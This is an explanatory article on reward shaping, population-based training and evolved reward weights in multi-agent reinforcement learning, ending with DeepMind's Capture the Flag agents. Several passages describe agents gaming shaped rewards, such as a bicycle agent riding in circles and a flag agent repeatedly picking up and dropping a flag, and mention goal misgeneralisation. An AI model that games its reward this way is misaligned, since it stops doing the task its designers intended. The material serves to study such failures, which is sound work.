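# Learned internal rewards and designers' objectives in multi-agent reinforcement learning

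## What designers want, what training selects for and what the agent is rewarded for

Multi-agent reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error in a shared environment. Each agent acts, receives a number as its reward, and adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Designers often care about one plain result, such as winning matches, but the reward an agent learns to increase frequently combines points for events along the way. Designers may set those points by hand, evolve them, tune them with gradient methods or have a language model write them, and the points can change during training.

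Suppose two teams of software players play a five-a-side ball game. The only true result is a win, a draw or a loss, decided when the clock stops. During play, each player also gains 1 point when its team scores, loses 1 when its team concedes, and gains 0.1 for winning the ball and 0.02 for completing a pass. A player that wins the ball twice and completes five passes in a 1–0 win finishes with 1.3 points. If the same player wins the ball ten times and completes eighty passes in a 1–2 loss, it finishes with 1.6 points, more than it earned in the win.

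### Points, returns and late results

A policy is an agent's rule for acting: given what the agent has observed so far, it assigns a probability to each available action. A reward is the number the agent receives at one time step. Reinforcement learning alters the policy so as to raise the expected sum of rewards, in which later rewards usually count for less. This sum is the discounted return. From step $t$ of a match that ends at step $T$ it is

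$$R_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \gamma^k r_{t+k}$$

where $r$ is the reward and $\gamma$, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1.

A Markov game extends this to several players. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each player, a rule that gives the probability of each next state from the current state and all the players' actions, and a separate reward function for each player. The return from a player's policy therefore depends on the other players' policies, which also change during training.

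The points in the ball game make up the player's internal reward, the signal that its own reinforcement learning maximises. Written out, it is a weighted sum:

$$r_t = \sum_i w_i\, e_{i,t}$$

Here $e_{i,t}$ is the number of times event $i$ happened at step $t$, and $w_i$ is the reward weight on that event. A negative weight on the opponents' scoring is a conceding penalty, and in the example this weight is −1.

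If designers dropped the events and rewarded the agent only for winning, it would be hard to work out which of many actions brought about the result, a problem called credit assignment. Suppose a match lasts 4,500 steps and a win gives a reward of 1. With $\gamma$ at 0.999, that win is worth about 0.011 at kick-off; with $\gamma$ at 0.99, it is worth about $2 \times 10^{-20}$. Moving $\gamma$ closer to 1 prevents this fading, but the agent still gets only one number for 4,500 of its own actions, mixed up with the actions of nine other players. A fine pass in a lost match is therefore discouraged as much as the blunder that lost it. Averaging over a great many matches would eventually separate the two, but beginners hardly ever score, so most of their early matches are draws with little to learn from.

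In *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning*, Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2018) trained agents to play Capture the Flag, a team video game. Comparison agents rewarded only for winning learned nothing. Points for events during the game give an agent feedback well before the game ends. Adding rewards to a sparse task reward is called reward shaping. One form, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged, but freely chosen event weights may change them.

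### Four things that "goal" can mean

The "goal" of a player in the ball game can mean four things. The designers' objective is what the people who build the system want it to achieve, such as a team that beats strong opponents it has never met. The selection measure is the number that determines which agents or reward weights are kept during training, such as the win rate against other training teams. The internal reward is the weighted sum of events that the agent is rewarded for. The pursued goal is what the trained policy steers towards in practice, including in situations unlike training. For instance, if the opponents stopped attacking, the player might try to score, or it might pass the ball around until time ran out.

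Of these, only the selection measure and the internal reward are stored as quantities that anyone can print out. The objective is what the designers want, and they may never have written it down exactly. Observers have to infer the pursued goal from behaviour. Bailey (2025), in *Continuously evolving rewards in an open-ended environment*, notes that it is hard to identify the rewards behind behaviour when goals emerge from within the system and change with the environment.

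Three links join the four, and each can break while the others hold.

A measure fails to capture the designers' objective when agents can score highly on it and still behave in ways the designers did not want. For example, a team can win nearly every match against its training partners and still play badly against a style that none of them used.

The link from measure to internal reward is a matter of whether an agent that collects more internal reward also scores better on the measure. When training searches for the reward weights automatically, the search has two levels, an arrangement known as bilevel optimisation:

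$$w^* = \arg\max_w M(\pi_w), \qquad \pi_w = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T} \gamma^t \sum_i w_i\, e_{i,t}\right]$$

The inner search looks for the policy $\pi_w$ that earns the most reward under the weights $w$. The outer search looks for the weights whose policy does best on the selection measure $M$. In practice the inner search never finishes, because agents play a limited number of matches. The outer search therefore favours weights that help the agent improve from its current skill level in the time available, and these need not be the weights that best describe winning. A bonus for touching the ball could help a beginner a great deal but be useless or even harmful to an expert.

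How an agent's internal reward relates to the goal it pursues depends on what its policy has learned from its rewards. Two policies can earn identical rewards in every training match and then behave differently in a new situation. Researchers use the term goal misgeneralisation when an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new situations even though its training reward was correct.

### Population-based training

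Population-based training (PBT) is a common way to run the two searches together. *Population Based Training of Neural Networks* (Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues, 2017) introduced it as a general method for tuning hyperparameters. These are settings that a learning process does not itself learn, such as the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. Reward weights can also be hyperparameters, and in one of the paper's experiments, on Atari games, PBT adjusted the weight on an agent's intrinsic reward.

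PBT trains many agents at once, each with its own neural network and hyperparameters. One round in a multi-agent game goes as follows.

1. Play. The agents play matches with and against each other, and each updates its network by reinforcement learning on its own internal reward.
2. Rate. After enough play for real learning to have taken place (between 1 and 10 million steps in the 2017 reinforcement learning experiments), the program compares the agents on the selection measure.
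3. Copy. A weak agent discards its network and hyperparameters and takes over those of a stronger one. Under one rule that Jaderberg and colleagues tested, an agent in the bottom 20% copies a random member of the top 20%. Under another it compares itself with one randomly drawn agent and copies only if a statistical test finds that agent better.
4. Mutate. The program changes the copied hyperparameters at random, typically multiplying each by 1.2 or 0.8, and play resumes from the copied network. No agent starts again from scratch.

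The rating has to come from outside the internal reward. An agent whose reward weights all doubled would collect twice the return without playing any better, so returns under different weights are not comparable. Match results are. A standard way to turn them into a single number is the Elo rating, which the physicist Arpad Elo devised for chess. If players A and B have ratings $E_A$ and $E_B$, the expected score of A, counting a draw as half a win, is

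$$P_A = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(E_B - E_A)/400}}$$

A player with a 200-point rating lead has an expected score of $1/(1 + 10^{-0.5})$, or about 0.76. After each match, the rating changes by a constant times the difference between the actual and expected scores. With a constant of 32, this favourite gains about 8 points for a win and loses about 24 for a defeat. In the chart Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues (2019) published for their *Capture the Flag* agents, those rewarded only for winning stayed near 500, the level of random play, while those trained with the full method reached nearly 1,600.

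Elo gives each player a single number. If A usually beats B, B usually beats C and C usually beats A, all three can have equal ratings, which predict an even match for every pair. A player's rating also depends on which opponents it played. An agent that population-based training (PBT) keeps for its high rating beats the current population, but that is a narrower goal than most designers have.

Copying and mutation make the final reward weights harder to interpret. A weak agent copies network and hyperparameters together, so a reward weight can spread through the population because it happened to be paired with a good network. Mutation also tends to shrink weights. One increase and one decrease multiply a weight by 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96, so if both are equally likely, a weight that makes no difference to results will typically have shrunk to about a third of its size after fifty mutations. Because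 both factors are positive, mutation never changes a weight's sign, so a penalty cannot become a bonus.

Jaderberg and colleagues use a toy problem to show that a training signal can be useful even when it differs greatly from the true objective. The aim is to maximise $Q = 1.2 - (\theta_0^2 + \theta_1^2)$, but the learner can follow only a stand-in, $\hat{Q} = 1.2 - (h_0\theta_0^2 + h_1\theta_1^2)$, whose weights $h$ are hyperparameters. Two learners start at $\theta = (0.9, 0.9)$, one with weights (1, 0) and the other with (0, 1), so each improves one coordinate and ignores the other. On their own, both stall at a $Q$ of about 0.4. When the weaker learner copies the stronger every four iterations and then slightly perturbs its weights $h$, the pair reaches the true maximum of 1.2. Most of the gain comes from the copying. Neither starting pair of weights resembles the true objective, but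 the lineage of copied parameters reaches the maximum by following different stand-ins at different times.

The same was true in a real task, a set of 3D navigation and memory levels. The 2017 team compared full PBT with training that used PBT's final hyperparameters from the start, and the fixed settings did worse. If reward weights behave like those hyperparameters, their final values are suited to the end of a run, and how they changed during the run is part of what training found.

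Selection of this kind is also short-sighted, since each comparison favours whatever has worked best so far. *Faster Improvement Rate Population Based Training* (2021) describes this problem for learning rates. Good hand-made schedules keep the rate high for much of training before lowering it, but PBT selects greedily and can end with poorer performance than such a schedule gives. Similarly, a reward weight that brings quick improvement could displace a better one. Larger populations help somewhat. In the 2017 experiments, populations of ten or fewer gave erratic and sometimes poor results, and 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent gains.

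### Inherited goals in an artificial world

The idea of evolving what an agent learns from dates back to at least the early 1990s. Ackley and Littman (1992), in *Interactions Between Learning and Evolution*, asked whether learning could occur with natural selection as the only feedback. Mitchell and Forrest (1993) describe the set-up in *Genetic Algorithms and Artificial Life*. Simulated creatures moved about a grid with food, predators and hiding places, and each had two small neural networks. The action network determined the creature's moves, and the evaluation network scored how good its situation was. A creature inherited an evaluation network that stayed fixed for life and the starting weights of its action network, which learning then altered. The reward for a move was the change in score from one step to the next, so moves that raised the score became more likely.

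The creatures starved, were killed by predators, or bred and passed on their genes with mutations. Nobody scored them from outside. In the terms above, survival and reproduction were the selection measure, and the evaluation network supplied the internal reward.

In the original chapter, populations that both learned and evolved survived longest, followed closely by those that only learned and distantly by those that only evolved. The chapter gave no measures of statistical uncertainty and left out many settings. *Survival Dynamics of Neural and Programmatic Policies in Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning* (Roupassov-Ruiz and Zuo, 2026) rebuilt the world and ran 4,000 trials per condition, stopping each at 2,000 steps. Populations survived for an average of 1,075 steps with both processes, 1,015 with learning alone and 837 with evolution alone. Creatures that wandered at random did better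 than those with evolution alone, averaging 864 steps. The order of the three conditions matches the original. Adding evolution to learning gave a small advantage, but the cut-off hides part of it, because 479 of the trials with both processes were still running at step 2,000, compared with 347 with learning alone.

The importance of the inherited evaluations changed over longer runs. Mitchell and Forrest report that in early generations the genes for valuing nearness to food were much the same across the population, while the genes for initial behaviour varied. Later the pattern reversed, because creatures by then approached food from birth without having to learn it, so a mutation that spoiled the evaluation did less harm. Ackley and Littman used the term "shielding" for a related effect, in which good inborn behaviour protects a bad evaluation network from selection. A late creature's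 evaluation of food could therefore be a very misleading guide to what selection favoured.

In PBT, by contrast, a copied agent receives the parent's learned network as well as its settings. It then keeps learning from its internal reward, so it can gradually lose behaviour that the reward no longer supports. Ackley and Littman also tested inheritance of acquired traits, in a separate experiment. According to Kevin Kelly's popular account in *Out of Control*, it found solutions almost twice as good as ordinary inheritance did on the harder problems they examined. Kelly also reports that Ackley edited the genes of successful creatures by hand to exploit resources they had missed. The edited creatures did better as individuals than any before them, but their populations were always smaller, and Ackley doubted that they would last more than 300 generations. This anecdote, which has no published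 figures, illustrates how a designer can improve individual performance without improving the population's prospects.

Ackley and Littman made it fairly easy for a good evaluation to evolve, because their evaluation network received the creature's health and energy directly as inputs. *Modeling the Evolution of Motivation* (Batali and Grundy, 1996) used worlds with sixteen states and four actions, where nothing in an agent's input marked which features of a state affected the agent's fitness. In some of these worlds the agents still evolved evaluations accurate enough for learning to improve their behaviour. The evaluations were also systematically distorted, and the distortions often made them better for learning than an accurate copy of the fitness function would have been. The distortions exploited regularities in the world, made its important features easier to learn and built useful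 strategies into the reward.

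## When an added reward changes what the agent should do

Distorted evaluations helped the agents in Batali and Grundy's worlds learn, but an added reward can also draw an agent away from its task. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm were teaching an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

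Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, illustrates the problem with a short chain of states. The agent loses 1 point for each step and gets 100 for the final step to the goal, and the designer adds 3 points for every step in the right direction. A step forward then adds 2 points and a step back subtracts 1, so an agent that goes back and forth gains a point every two steps. If there is no discounting or time limit, it can collect more than 100 points without ever reaching the goal.

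### Bonuses that cancel

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced well-known failures of shaping to the form of the bonus, and gave a form that avoids them. The designer assigns every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might measure how close the agent is to the goal. When the agent moves from $s$ to $s'$, it receives

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

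on top of the task reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor in the agent's own return. The theorem is about a single agent in a Markov decision process, the one-player version of a Markov game. Every policy that is optimal with the bonus is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along any path. Over two steps they come to

$$\gamma\Phi(s_1) - \Phi(s_0) + \gamma\big(\gamma\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_1)\big) = \gamma^2\Phi(s_2) - \Phi(s_0)$$

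The potential of the middle state drops out. The same thing happens at every later step, which is why mathematicians call such a sum telescoping:

$$\sum_{k=0}^{T-1}\gamma^k\big(\gamma\Phi(s_{k+1}) - \Phi(s_k)\big) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

If play never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term on the right goes to zero, leaving $-\Phi(s_0)$, which depends only on where the agent started. The bonus therefore shifts every policy's return by the same amount and doesn't change their ranking. As Klassen points out, this also means that nearly optimal policies stay nearly optimal. In his chain, with potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, the agent gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 4 for a step back. It loses 2 points on the round trip, the same as without the bonus.

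Suppose an agent in a flag game can pick up a flag and drop it again, with one step for each action and $\gamma = 0.99$. The designer gives 1 point for every pick-up, hoping the agent will carry the flag home. An agent that picks up and drops the flag forever collects $1 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^4 + \dots$, or about 50 points. If it instead carried a flag home every 20 steps, for 5 points each time, it would collect about 28 points, including the pick-up bonuses, so the agent does better by repeatedly picking up and dropping the flag.

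A potential-based bonus would give the agent a potential of 1 while it holds the flag and 0 otherwise. Picking up the flag then earns 0.99 points. Dropping it one step later loses 1 point, which discounting reduces to 0.99, so the two cancel. Carrying the flag home also returns the potential to 0. The bonus therefore adds nothing to either plan in the long run, and the agent's choice between them depends on the 5 points per capture.

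If a match ends while the agent is holding the flag, the term $\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)$ remains, and the agent can gain by holding the flag until the end. The standard remedy is to give every final state a potential of zero, so that the last step cancels any added reward the agent still has from holding the flag. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, credits Grześ (2017) with showing that a learner can converge to a different solution when designers don't do this.

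Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying the whole reward by a positive constant, no other change to the reward is safe in every environment. A different bonus may still be harmless in a particular game, but proving it requires assumptions about that game or the bonus. Bahrpeyma reviews several constructions of this kind. In one, which Forbes and colleagues proposed in a 2024 preprint, an agent can receive bonuses for exploring as long as later deductions cancel them in full by the end of the episode.

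### Points for goals and the final result

Designers who add rewards for events usually don't subtract them later, so the theorem does not guarantee that their original objective is preserved. Suppose a football match has time for at most one more goal, and a team can either attack or defend. It gains 1 point if it scores and loses a set number of points, the conceding penalty, if it concedes. The odds below are invented.

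| | Attack | Defend |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of scoring | 40% | 5% |
| Chance of conceding | 30% | 5% |
| Expected points with a conceding penalty of 1 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Expected points with a conceding penalty of 1.5 | −0.05 | −0.025 |
| Chance of keeping a 1–0 lead | 70% | 95% |
| Chance of equalising from 0–1 | 40% | 5% |

The team should attack if the conceding penalty is below 1.4 and defend if it is above. A team that cares only about the result should defend when it leads and attack when it trails, but a fixed penalty favors the same choice in both situations. A penalty above 1.4 is therefore wrong when the team trails, and one below 1.4 is wrong when it leads. No single penalty makes the points equivalent to the result here, though some will win more matches than others.

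The designers could reward the result and use the goal difference as a potential. With $\gamma = 1$, a goal would still bring 1 point at once, which helps with credit assignment. At the final whistle, those points would be cancelled, leaving only the reward for the result. The agent would therefore have no lasting reason to prefer a 4–3 win to a 1–0 win.

### Several agents learning at once

When other agents are also learning, an agent's best policy depends on theirs, so theorists usually look for a Nash equilibrium instead of a single optimum. A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one per agent, in which no agent could raise its expected return by changing only its own policy.

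Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping leaves these equilibria unchanged. If all the other agents' policies are held fixed, the remaining agent faces a single-agent problem. By the same telescoping sum, its bonus shifts the return from every course of play by $-\Phi(s_0)$, so its best responses stay the same. The argument applies to each agent, however many of them receive a bonus. Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011) gave a separate proof for general-sum stochastic games, which are Markov games where one player's gain need not be another's loss.

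A game can have several equilibria, though, and shaping can change which one the agents reach. Devlin and Kudenko tested this in a small coordination game for two agents. The first agent chooses between a safe branch, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky branch, where each agent picks one of two actions. The agents receive 10 if their actions match and -10 if they differ. Choosing the safe branch is an equilibrium, and so is choosing the risky branch and matching on either action. A mismatch is not, because the first agent would do better on the safe branch.

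Over 100 runs of 100,000 episodes each, agents with no bonus learned to match 72% of the time. With potentials that rose towards the matching outcome, they did so 100% of the time. Moving the highest potential to the mismatch reduced matching to 0%, but the agents did not learn to mismatch either. They settled on the safe branch, which is a worse result than matching but still an equilibrium of the original game. They settled after about 10,000 episodes, compared with 29,000 for agents with no bonus.

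Another group received fixed bonuses that were not potential-based, including 10 points for entering the risky branch and 30 for a mismatch. A mismatch was now worth $10 + 30 - 10 = 30$ points, a match $10 + 10 = 20$, and the safe branch 9. These agents did learn to mismatch, which they had no reason to do in the original game.

An earlier result by Wiewiora (2003) helps explain why a bonus that leaves every equilibrium intact can still change the outcome. Many learners estimate the return from each action in each state and use these estimates to choose. For such a learner, a bonus based on a fixed potential $\Phi$ has the same effect as adding $\Phi(s)$ to its starting estimates for state $s$. A single learner that explores enough will eventually correct poor starting estimates. With two learners, the partner adapts to a learner's early choices before the learner corrects its estimates.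 The bonus can therefore lead the pair away from the 10-point outcome the designer wants.

### Potentials and weights that change

Researchers had also assumed that a bonus must settle down before the agent can. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, showed that it need not. They let the potential depend on time and required the program to use the value that applied when the agent was in each state:

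$$F(s, t, s', t') = \gamma\,\Phi(s', t') - \Phi(s, t)$$

Here $t$ is the time the agent arrived in $s$, and $t'$ is the time it arrived in $s'$. The next step subtracts the same potential that was added on arrival, so the sum still telescopes. The added reward preserves optimal policies for one agent and Nash equilibria for several.

As a stress test, the researchers drew a new random potential between 0 and 50 every time an agent entered a state. In a maze whose shortest route takes 41 steps, agents with these bonuses learned more slowly but still found the shortest route. In a version of the coordination game with training shortened to 500 episodes, agents with no bonus learned to match in fewer than 10% of cases. Random potentials raised that share, even though they contained no information about the game. No group settled on mismatching. The random bonuses changed how the agents explored,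 which happened to help in this game.

Changing event weights during training, as PBT can, differs from changing a potential. A reward for each pick-up has no matching penalty for each drop, so it does not cancel even when its weight is constant. Raising the weight from 1 to 2 doubles the reward from the loop. In the football example, raising the conceding penalty from 1 to 1.5 turned attack into defence. Each new set of weights defines a new game, whose optimal policies and equilibria may differ from those of the last. If two agents in a population have different weights, changing one agent's weights can also change the other's best response.

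A bonus that penalizes drops can still give the agent the wrong incentive if the bonus's weight changes. Let $\gamma = 1$ and suppose the program multiplies each pick-up reward and drop penalty by the current weight. An agent that picks up the flag at weight 2 and drops it at weight 1 keeps 1 point, which rewards it for holding the flag while the weight falls. The 2012 formula prevents this by subtracting 1 point when the weight changes.

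### The best reward for a limited learner

So far the aim has been to leave the optimal policy alone. That matters most if the agent will eventually find an optimal policy, and real learners have limited time, memory and foresight. Singh, Lewis and Barto, in work from 2009 and 2010, approached reward design from the opposite direction. They asked which reward makes a given learner do best by its designers' standard, whether or not the reward resembles that standard. This is the optimal reward problem:

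$$r^* = \arg\max_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \mathbb{E}\big[F(h)\big], \qquad h \sim \text{the life of learner } A \text{ when it learns from } r$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of rewards under consideration, $h$ is everything that happens during the learner's life, including its early mistakes, and $F$ now stands for the designers' score for that life. The average also covers the environments the learner may meet. The bilevel problem described earlier assumes the best policy for each reward, while this one uses an actual, limited learner. If the learner always acted as well as possible, no reward could work better than $F$, but a different reward can work better for a weaker learner. Later researchers extended the problem to teams, whose members may each need a different reward.

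Suppose an agent has to choose between tagging an opponent now, which its designers value at 0.05, and starting a 40-step run to capture a flag, which they value at 1. The agent learns with $\gamma = 0.9$. If its rewards equal the designers' values, the capture is worth $0.9^{40}$, or about 0.015, when it chooses, so it tags. If the designers reward a capture with 5 points, the capture is worth about 0.074, so the agent runs for the flag. The exaggerated reward therefore serves the designers better than an accurate one. Adding a potential-based bonus to the accurate rewards could not have helped, because it preserves the best policy for $\gamma = 0.9$, which is to tag.

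The exaggerated reward suits only this learner. For an agent with $\gamma = 0.999$, an accurate reward already makes the capture worth 0.96. If the 5-point reward stayed in place, this more far-sighted agent would give up thirty tags, worth 1.5 to the designers, for a single capture worth 1.

Usaratniwart, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolutionary Bilevel Reward Shaping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, ran a search of this kind for agents limited by their experience. The agents controlled simulated bodies and could practise in only a few environments, whose physics differed from that of the test environments. Policies trained on the ordinary reward tended to do well in practice and much worse in the tests.

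The method first trains a policy on the ordinary reward. An evolutionary search then proposes a batch of altered rewards, and a copy of the policy trains on each one for a fixed number of steps. The search scores each copy by its ordinary reward in separate validation environments and uses the scores to propose better rewards. The best copy becomes the starting point for the next batch. Usaratniwart and colleagues report that the resulting agents did better in unseen environments than agents trained on the ordinary reward alone, and about as well as agents trained directly in both the training and validation environments.

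The ordinary reward was thus the right measure of success but not the best reward for training. However, the comparison does not isolate the effect of the altered rewards, because the method also used validation scores that the ordinary learner lacked and repeatedly kept the policy that scored best on them. As with PBT, part of the gain may have come from copying good policies.

The theorem and the optimal reward problem are compatible because Ng and colleagues described which policies are best in principle, while Singh, Lewis and Barto were concerned with what a particular learner achieves. A designer who uses the theorem can rule out some bad incentives before training starts. A designer who works on the optimal reward problem relies on the selection measure to detect them, and will miss any that do not lower the score. An observer also cannot infer a single reward from good play, since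 the theorem alone shows that infinitely many rewards have the same optimal policies.

### What survives in deep learning systems

In modern systems, a neural network estimates returns or chooses actions, often learning from its own changing estimates. The theorems are about which policies are optimal in a game, so they hold whether the player uses a table or a network. A fixed potential that is zero at the end of the match therefore keeps its guarantee. But the theorem does not ensure that a network will find an optimal policy, and Bahrpeyma stresses that a proof about the reward does not cover a deep implementation of it.

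The guarantee breaks more easily when the potential changes during training. Many systems store past steps and learn from them repeatedly, a technique called experience replay. Bahrpeyma distinguishes two ways of updating the bonus on a stored step. If the program recalculates the potential of the state the agent entered but keeps the old potential of the state it left, the terms no longer cancel and the proof fails. If it recalculates both with the latest potential, the bonus has the safe form at that moment. The learner still faces a slightly different problem after each update, and the theorem does not show that it will keep up with these changes.

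A similar difficulty arises when the potential comes from the agent's own estimates of future reward, because the potential then depends on the contents of the network as well as the state of the game. A proof that treats the network's contents as part of the state does not show that the original game's optimal policies remain optimal. In 2015, Harutyunyan and colleagues proposed a method for turning advice into changing potentials and claimed that it preserved optimal policies. Later work refuted that claim, so the survey downgrades the method.

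Some shaping is safe in theory but still hinders learning. Adding the same constant to every potential does not change which policies are optimal, but Müller and Kudenko (2025), whose experiments Bahrpeyma describes, found that it measurably changed how well shaping worked in deep reinforcement learning. A possible reason is that the constant changes the reward at each step. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a potential of −5, an agent that stands still receives $0.99 \times (-5) + 5 = 0.05$ at every step. With a potential of +5, it loses 0.05. In the long run this affects every policy equally, but the estimates of an agent that has tried only a few actions do not yet reflect that. The small bonus may lead it to repeat those actions, while the small penalty gives it a reason to try others.

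The agent can even receive a negative bonus for a small improvement. If a useful step raises the potential from 5 to 5.04, the bonus is $0.99 \times 5.04 - 5$, or about −0.01, which is still higher than the −0.05 the agent would have received for standing still.

Correcting the bias that a bonus introduces can also remove the bonus's benefit. In Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game with rare rewards, agents often receive a bonus for exploring. Bahrpeyma reports that Forbes and colleagues found in 2025 that earlier corrections, which made the exploration bonus potential-based, did no better in this game than exploration without shaping. Their newer method kept the benefit. It uses the agent's own estimates to adjust the bonus only as much as needed to stop a worse action from looking better than a good one. Its guarantee holds if training settles on stable policies.

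Rewards tuned by results have weaker theoretical support. In Bahrpeyma's broad but not systematic selection of methods, none of those that add a bonus to the task reward and adjust it according to measured performance has a proof that it preserves the optimal policies exactly. One of them, a 2020 method by Hu and colleagues, is close to tuning event weights, since an outer search adjusts the weight on a bonus to raise the true reward. When an internal reward replaces the task reward altogether, the signal no longer contains an original reward whose optimal policies a theorem could preserve, so the case for the weights rests on how well the agents trained on them perform.

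## Evolved reward weights in Capture the Flag

DeepMind's Capture the Flag agents learned from an internal reward that had no term for winning. Match results affected training only through the agents' Elo ratings, which influenced match pairings and determined which agents copied others. Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues described the agents in a 2018 preprint and published the peer-reviewed version, *Human-level performance in 3D multiplayer games with population-based reinforcement learning*, in *Science* in 2019.

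### The game and its two objectives

Each team has a flag at its base. To capture the opposing team's flag, a player touches it, carries it home and runs into its own team's flag, which must be at the base. Players can also tag opponents. A tagged player drops any flag it is carrying and reappears at its own base after a delay. The carrier's teammate can pick up the dropped flag, while a player from the team that owns it can return it to base by touching it. The team with more captures after five minutes wins.

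The agents trained in teams of two on a wide range of computer-generated maps, some indoor mazes and others open outdoor terrain. Each agent saw only a small image of the view in front of it and chose an action 15 times a second, or 4,500 times a match. Training lasted about 450,000 matches. The designers wanted skills that would carry over to new maps, unfamiliar teammates and teams of other sizes.

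Jaderberg and colleagues called the result the For The Win (FTW) agent and described its training with two objectives. In slightly simplified notation, the inner objective for agent $p$ is

$$J_{\text{inner}}(\pi_p \mid w_p) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\, w_p(\rho_{p,t})\right]$$

Here $\rho_{p,t}$ is the game event that agent $p$ registers at step $t$, and $w_p$ is the agent's own table of reward weights, which turns each event into a number. The average covers the maps, team-mates and opponents that the agent may meet. Reinforcement learning changes the policy $\pi_p$ to raise this sum. The outer objective is

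$$J_{\text{outer}}(w_p, \phi_p) = \mathbb{E}\big[\,P(\text{agent } p\text{'s team wins})\,\big]$$

where $\phi_p$ stands for the agent's other hyperparameters, such as its learning rate. It judges the weights and hyperparameters by the results of the policy they produce. A draw counts as a coin toss, so it is worth half a win, and a 1–0 win counts as much as a 9–0 win.

For selection, the program could only estimate this win probability, using Elo ratings from training matches. To compare two agents, it predicted how two copies of one would do against two copies of the other, assuming that a team's strength is the sum of its members' ratings. Training matches never tested these predictions directly, because each match used four different members of the population. The program also favoured players of similar skill when drawing them for a match. An opponent that an agent was expected to beat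 five times in six was about a seventh as likely to be drawn as an equal opponent. The ratings therefore came largely from close matches within the population.

### Thirteen events with fixed signs

The internal reward depended on 13 events. Quake III Arena, the game on which DeepMind built the environment, has default point values for these events, and Jaderberg and colleagues used them for the comparison agents with hand-set rewards. For the FTW agents, they chose only whether the reward for each event should be positive or negative.

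| Event | Sign in FTW agents | Quake default |
|---|---|---|
| Agent captures the flag | + | 6 |
| Agent picks up the flag | + | 1 |
| Agent returns its own team's flag | + | 1 |
| Team-mate captures the flag | + | 5 |
| Team-mate picks up the flag | + | 0 |
| Team-mate returns the team's flag | + | 0 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has the flag | + | 2 |
| Agent tags an opponent who has no flag | + | 1 |
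| Opponent tags the agent while it has the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponent tags the agent while it has no flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents capture the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents pick up the flag | − | 0 |
| Opponents return their own flag | − | 0 |

The Quake defaults include no penalties, so an agent trained on them loses no reward when the opponents score. It still has some reason to defend, because it earns points for tagging a flag carrier and returning the flag, and its team cannot score while its own flag is away. But these points also give it a reason to let attackers take the flag. Tagging an attacker who has not yet reached the flag earns 1 point, while tagging the carrier and then returning the flag earns 3 in total. Jaderberg and colleagues do not report whether any agent exploited this.

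For each FTW agent, the program drew the starting size of the reward weights at random from a log-uniform distribution between 0.1 and 10, so a value between 0.1 and 1 was as likely as one between 1 and 10. The published formula does not specify whether each agent got one number for all its weights or a separate number for each event. Separate numbers seem more likely, because a single number would have started all 13 weights at the same size, yet the agents had a particularly large weight on pick-ups early in training.

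Every FTW agent therefore started with a penalty for conceding, which mutation could shrink but never remove or turn into a bonus. The designers had already specified that conceding was bad, so evolution only had to set the size of the penalty. In a 2019 blog post, Jaderberg and colleagues wrote that learned rewards let agents "generate their own internal goals, such as capturing a flag". That overstates what the agents worked out for themselves, because the designers had listed flag captures among the events and made their weight positive. The post also presents the match result as the agents' only reinforcement signal, although the events and their signs gave the agents substantial guidance too.

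### How weights spread and changed

The population had 30 agents. From time to time, the program compared an agent with another drawn at random, and the weaker one could copy the stronger one's policy, reward weights and hyperparameters. Each copied weight then had a 5% chance of going up or down by 20%. An agent had to play 1,000 matches before it could go through this process again. Doubling a weight takes at least four increases, since $1.2^4 \approx 2.07$.

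In the preprint, Jaderberg and colleagues write that an agent could copy another if its estimated probability of winning was "less than 70%". Read literally, this allows an agent to copy an equal, or even an agent it has a 65% chance of beating. They may have meant that the better agent needed at least a 70% chance of winning, which under the formula for teams would take a lead of about 74 Elo points per agent. If equals could copy each other, reward weights would often have spread by luck, whereas a 74-point lead would usually reflect some real difference in skill.

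Even a real difference in skill need not come from the reward weights, because agents copied them together with policies. For example, one agent might have a conceding penalty of 0.3 and a poor learning rate, while another has a penalty of 3 and a good learning rate. The second would learn faster and win more, and the first would then copy its policy, penalty and learning rate. The pair's average penalty would rise from 1.65 to 3, even if the penalty had no effect on any match.

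Early in training, reward weights probably often spread because the agents that had them learned well for other reasons. The program drew the agents' starting learning rates from a 500-fold range, so some agents must have been much better placed to learn than others, and their reward weights would have been copied along with their networks. After enough copying, the 30 agents would have been closely related, so agreement among their reward weights would be weak evidence that those weights were good. Similar final values in separate populations with different starting weights would be better evidence. An experimenter could also test the reward weights by swapping them between agents without changing the networks.

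Changing a reward weight changed what the agent observed as well as what it learned to seek, because the network received its previous reward as an input.

### The three published weights

Jaderberg and colleagues plotted the relative size of three of the 13 weights during training. The weight on picking up the opponents' flag was large at first and later fell. The reward for tagging an opponent and the penalty for a capture by the opponents both doubled. The plot leaves out the other ten weights, including those on captures by the agent and by its team-mate.

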